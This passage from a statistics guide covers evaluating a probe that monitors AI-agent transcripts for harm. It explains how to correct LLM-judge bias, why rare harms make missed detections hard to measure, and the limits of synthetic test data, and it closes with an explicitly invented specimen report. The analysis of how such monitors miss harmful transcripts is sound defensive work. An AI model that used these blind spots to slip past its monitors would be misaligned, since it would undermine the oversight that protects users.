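Suppose the probe's true error is 3% and the judge disagrees with it on 90% of its errors and on 3% of its correct answers. Among the 100 human-labelled transcripts, the probe makes 3 errors. The judge disagrees with it on all three and on three others. On the 2,000 other transcripts, the judge disagrees with the probe 112 times. The standard errors below use the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues with the true rates:

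| Method | Estimated error | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 5.6% | 0.5 | none, because it is biased |
| 100 human labels alone | 3.0% | 1.7 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6% | 2.1 | 66 |
| PPI | 2.6% | 1.8 | 85 |
| PPI++ | 2.8% | 1.3 | 166 |

Using the judge alone gives a narrow interval around a biased estimate. Two of the three corrections remove the bias but give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge. The judge and the probe are each correct about 97% of the time, so the judge is wrong in about half of their disagreements.

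Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a study with PPI++:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N))

where N is the total number of transcripts and ρ is the correlation between y and ŷ. In the example, ρ² is 0.42, which gives the 166 in the table. Unlimited judge labels would raise this only to 171. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4 and says that one below 0.2 isn't worth the trouble. The method needs at least 15 human labels, and preferably 30, for each condition. Three errors are still too few to estimate λ or the standard error well, so PPI++ is safer for outcomes more common than this probe's mistakes.

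The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo simulated tests for differences run directly on judge scores. With a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's κ) of 0.81, which many papers would call almost perfect, about 37% of tests found a difference where none existed, instead of the intended 5%. The correction requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample that the team has not used to improve the judge's prompt.

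### When judge corrections fail

The corrections rely on different assumptions. PPI and PPI++ need the human-labelled transcripts to come from the same source as the rest, with the same share of errors. Rogan–Gladen allows that share to differ as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen because teams often collect human labels once and reuse them on new data.

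The Rogan–Gladen correction increases the estimate's variance. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is better than one from the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50% and, by the same formula, at least 97.3% when it is 3%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though one judge did meet the requirement on an easier benchmark.

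Reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another can also reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and is 0 for a judge no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Applying one model's error rates to both gave a negative estimate of the difference in accuracy, with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model. The team would therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each classifier, because the judge may make the same mistakes as one classifier but not another.

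In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. They estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict the error rates to 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. Fitting each level of judge confidence separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

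### Sampling rare harm

Oversampling harmful transcripts distorts accuracy and precision but not the true and false positive rates, because each rate is calculated within one class. However, if the team finds the harmful transcripts by reading only what the probe flagged, the measured true positive rate will be 100% regardless of how many the probe missed.

Sampling from real traffic avoids this bias but takes a lot of labels. Suppose the probe flags 2,094 of 100,000 transcripts, and the team labels 100 random flagged ones and 100 random unflagged ones. It finds 5 harmful transcripts among the flagged and none among the unflagged. The weighted estimate is about 105 harmful transcripts, and the probe caught all of them. But a sample of 100 is small enough that up to 3% of the unflagged transcripts could be harmful. The probe would then have missed about 2,900 harmful transcripts, and its true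 positive rate would be below 4%. To show that the probe catches 90% of harmful transcripts, the team would have to read more than 20,000 unflagged ones.

Sorting the unflagged transcripts by score helps only if nearly all the harmful ones score just below the threshold. A second, unrelated detector can also find missed transcripts, but the count will still exclude any harmful transcript that both detectors miss.

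A judge doesn't solve the problem either. If its specificity is 99% and the team measures it on 50 harmless transcripts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. That is fourteen times the share of traffic that is harmful (0.1%), so the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be useless.

### Synthetic transcripts

Transcripts written by a language model are most useful for training, where an odd style does little harm if the test data are real. They also help with targeted checks, such as the one Wang and colleagues ran using harmless rewrites of harmful requests.

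Synthetic transcripts can mislead as test data, especially if the same model wrote the training transcripts. With 50 real harmful transcripts, the standard error of a 96% true positive rate is 2.8 points. If the true positive rate is 3 points higher on synthetic transcripts than on real ones, even a million synthetic transcripts give a worse estimate than those 50. The team should report synthetic results separately and leave them out of the main counts.

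### A specimen report

The report below completes the running example. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | First filter before a slower classifier |
| Source | One internal trial of the agent. Red-teamers produced 150 harmful transcripts, and employees doing ordinary work produced 150 harmless ones. No two transcripts share a seed prompt. |
| Labels | Two people labelled each transcript. They disagreed on 4 of the 100 test transcripts, and a third person decided. |
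| Split | 200 for training and 100 for testing, each half harmful |
| Versions tried | 128, compared by cross-validation on the training transcripts. The team tested only the chosen version, once. |
| Threshold | Flag if the probability exceeds one half, a rule fixed before training |
| Random-label control | 100% training accuracy and 49% cross-validated accuracy |
| Baselines on the same test | Word-frequency classifier, 88 of 100; prompted judge, 95 of 100 |

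| Measure | Count | 95% interval | One-sided 95% limit | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 48 of 50 | 86.3 to 99.5% | at least 87.9% | at least 85% |
| False positive rate | 1 of 50 | 0.05 to 10.6% | at most 9.1% | at most 10% |
| Accuracy | 97 of 100 | 91.5 to 99.4% | at least 92.4% | none |

The table leaves out the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, because it depends on the base rate. F1 is 0.97 on the balanced test set but would be about 0.09 if one transcript in 1,000 were harmful. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. For F1, they recommend instead a Bayesian interval based on all four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

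The trial supports the claim that, on new transcripts produced in the same way, the probe catches at least 85% of harmful transcripts and flags at most 10% of harmless ones. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The trial also supports the claim that the probe is more accurate than the word-frequency classifier on this source. The two classified 11 test transcripts differently, and the probe was right on 10 of them. If they were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 1%.

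**Claims not supported.**

- *The probe works on customers' transcripts.* All the data come from one trial in which red-teamers produced every harmful transcript, so the probe may be detecting their style.
- *A flag is reliable enough to alert a person.* If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from below 1% to about 65%.
- *The probe is better than the prompted judge.* They disagreed on four test transcripts, and the probe was right on three.
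- *The probe catches data theft.* It caught all six examples in the test, but with so few it could still miss up to 39% of such cases.
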